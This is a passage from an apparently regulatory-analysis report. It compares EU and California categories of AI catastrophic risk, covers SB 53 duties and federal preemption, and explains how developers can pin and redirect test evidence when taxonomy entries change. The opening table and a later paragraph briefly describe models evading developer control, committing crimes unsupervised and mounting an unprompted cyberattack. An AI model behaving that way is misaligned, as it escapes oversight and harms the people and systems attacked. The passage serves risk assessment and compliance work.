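| Loss of control | The model evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a crime such as murder, extortion or theft unsupervised | The model commits a crime without meaningful human intervention |
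| Harmful manipulation | No entry of its own, though theft by deception counts | No entry of its own |

The cyber row matters most for testing. If a criminal gang used a model to write malware and shut down 40 hospitals, the EU's entry would clearly apply, but California's arguably would not, because people directed the attack. A study of how much a model helps human hackers is therefore good evidence for the EU but may be irrelevant in California. A test of whether agents attack systems unprompted would count for both.

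The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of unsupervised cyberattack that California describes, but it fell short of the state's thresholds because nobody died and the losses were far below $1 billion. The EU requires providers to assess loss of control without applying any such threshold.

SB 53 also affects the companies' own lists. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each company still chooses its own thresholds and may lawfully set ones that are easy to meet. But if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can no longer drop a category without disclosing the change.

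Federal law could override some of this. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on 29 November that attempts to do so had so far come from the executive branch and that none was a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the bill.

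### Voluntary federal measures

Federal policy so far relies on voluntary commitments. The White House reached an accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026, but it creates no legal requirements that an assessor could check a model against.

The White House finalised a separate, voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so outsiders could not match a company's evidence to it.

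### When an entry changes

All these lists will change, and a developer may need its evidence for years. To keep that evidence usable, the developer needs a pin, which records the version of the list a test used, and a redirect, a note from the publisher that links an old entry to whatever replaced it.

The Eticas entry on leaked personal data shows how they work together. Suppose a developer ran 30,000 trials without a leaked address and filed the result under "pii-leakage", version 2.0.0, with the mechanism, the model tested and the date. Version 3.0.0 then replaced that entry with "sensitive-information-leakage", which also covers business secrets. An auditor who opens the file would take these steps:

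1. Leave the old record as it is. The test answered the old definition, and changing the label would misreport what the developer did.
2. Follow the redirect to the new entry and add a row there that points back to the old record.
3. Compare the two definitions. The new one is broader, so the 30,000 trials cover only part of it.
4. List what is missing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues named three mechanisms for the old entry and four for the new one, and the developer tested only disclosure. It has no evidence about business secrets either.
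5. Run the missing tests and file them under version 3.0.0.

Without the pin, the file would seem to show that the model never leaks business secrets, though nobody had tested for this. Without the redirect, the record would be filed under a heading that no longer exists, and the new heading would look empty. Eticas keeps its retired entries, including one whole category and seven sub-groups, so that old references can still be looked up.

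Other kinds of change need different treatment:

| Change | Case | Where a redirect should lead | What happens to old evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | OpenAI divided Model Autonomy into AI self-improvement and two Research Categories | To all three | The developer assigns each test to the part it measured, and some parts may start empty |
| Deletion | OpenAI removed persuasion | To the reason for removing it | The developer keeps it, since it may still count towards the EU's harmful manipulation |
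| Renumbering | MIT swapped 4.2 and 4.3 | To the entry with the same name | The developer corrects the number and repeats nothing |

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning has been through several such changes. The page for the first draft, from NIST (2019), has a note directing readers to the 2023 edition that replaced it. The next edition, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), is numbered AI 100-2e2025, so citing it by number also identifies the year.

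In November 2026 NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a new draft numbered SP 2400-102e2026. The draft adds an index of attacks on agents, and its announcement uses "SI" for "AI" throughout. ExecutiveGov explains that a recent executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in non-statutory documents. Someone searching for the old number or term could easily miss the new edition. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so a developer should keep its evidence keyed to the 2025 edition for now.

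The same order could complicate the Texas defence, because the statute identifies NIST's profile by its full title, which begins "Artificial Intelligence". If NIST renamed the next edition, a court would probably accept it as the same document, and the statute also allows other recognised frameworks. The phrase "most recent version" is a bigger problem because the Texas chapter has no transition period. A company that had keyed all its evidence to the 2024 edition would be a version behind on the day NIST published a new profile. EASA, by contrast, holds an aircraft applicant to one set of rules for as long as the application lasts.
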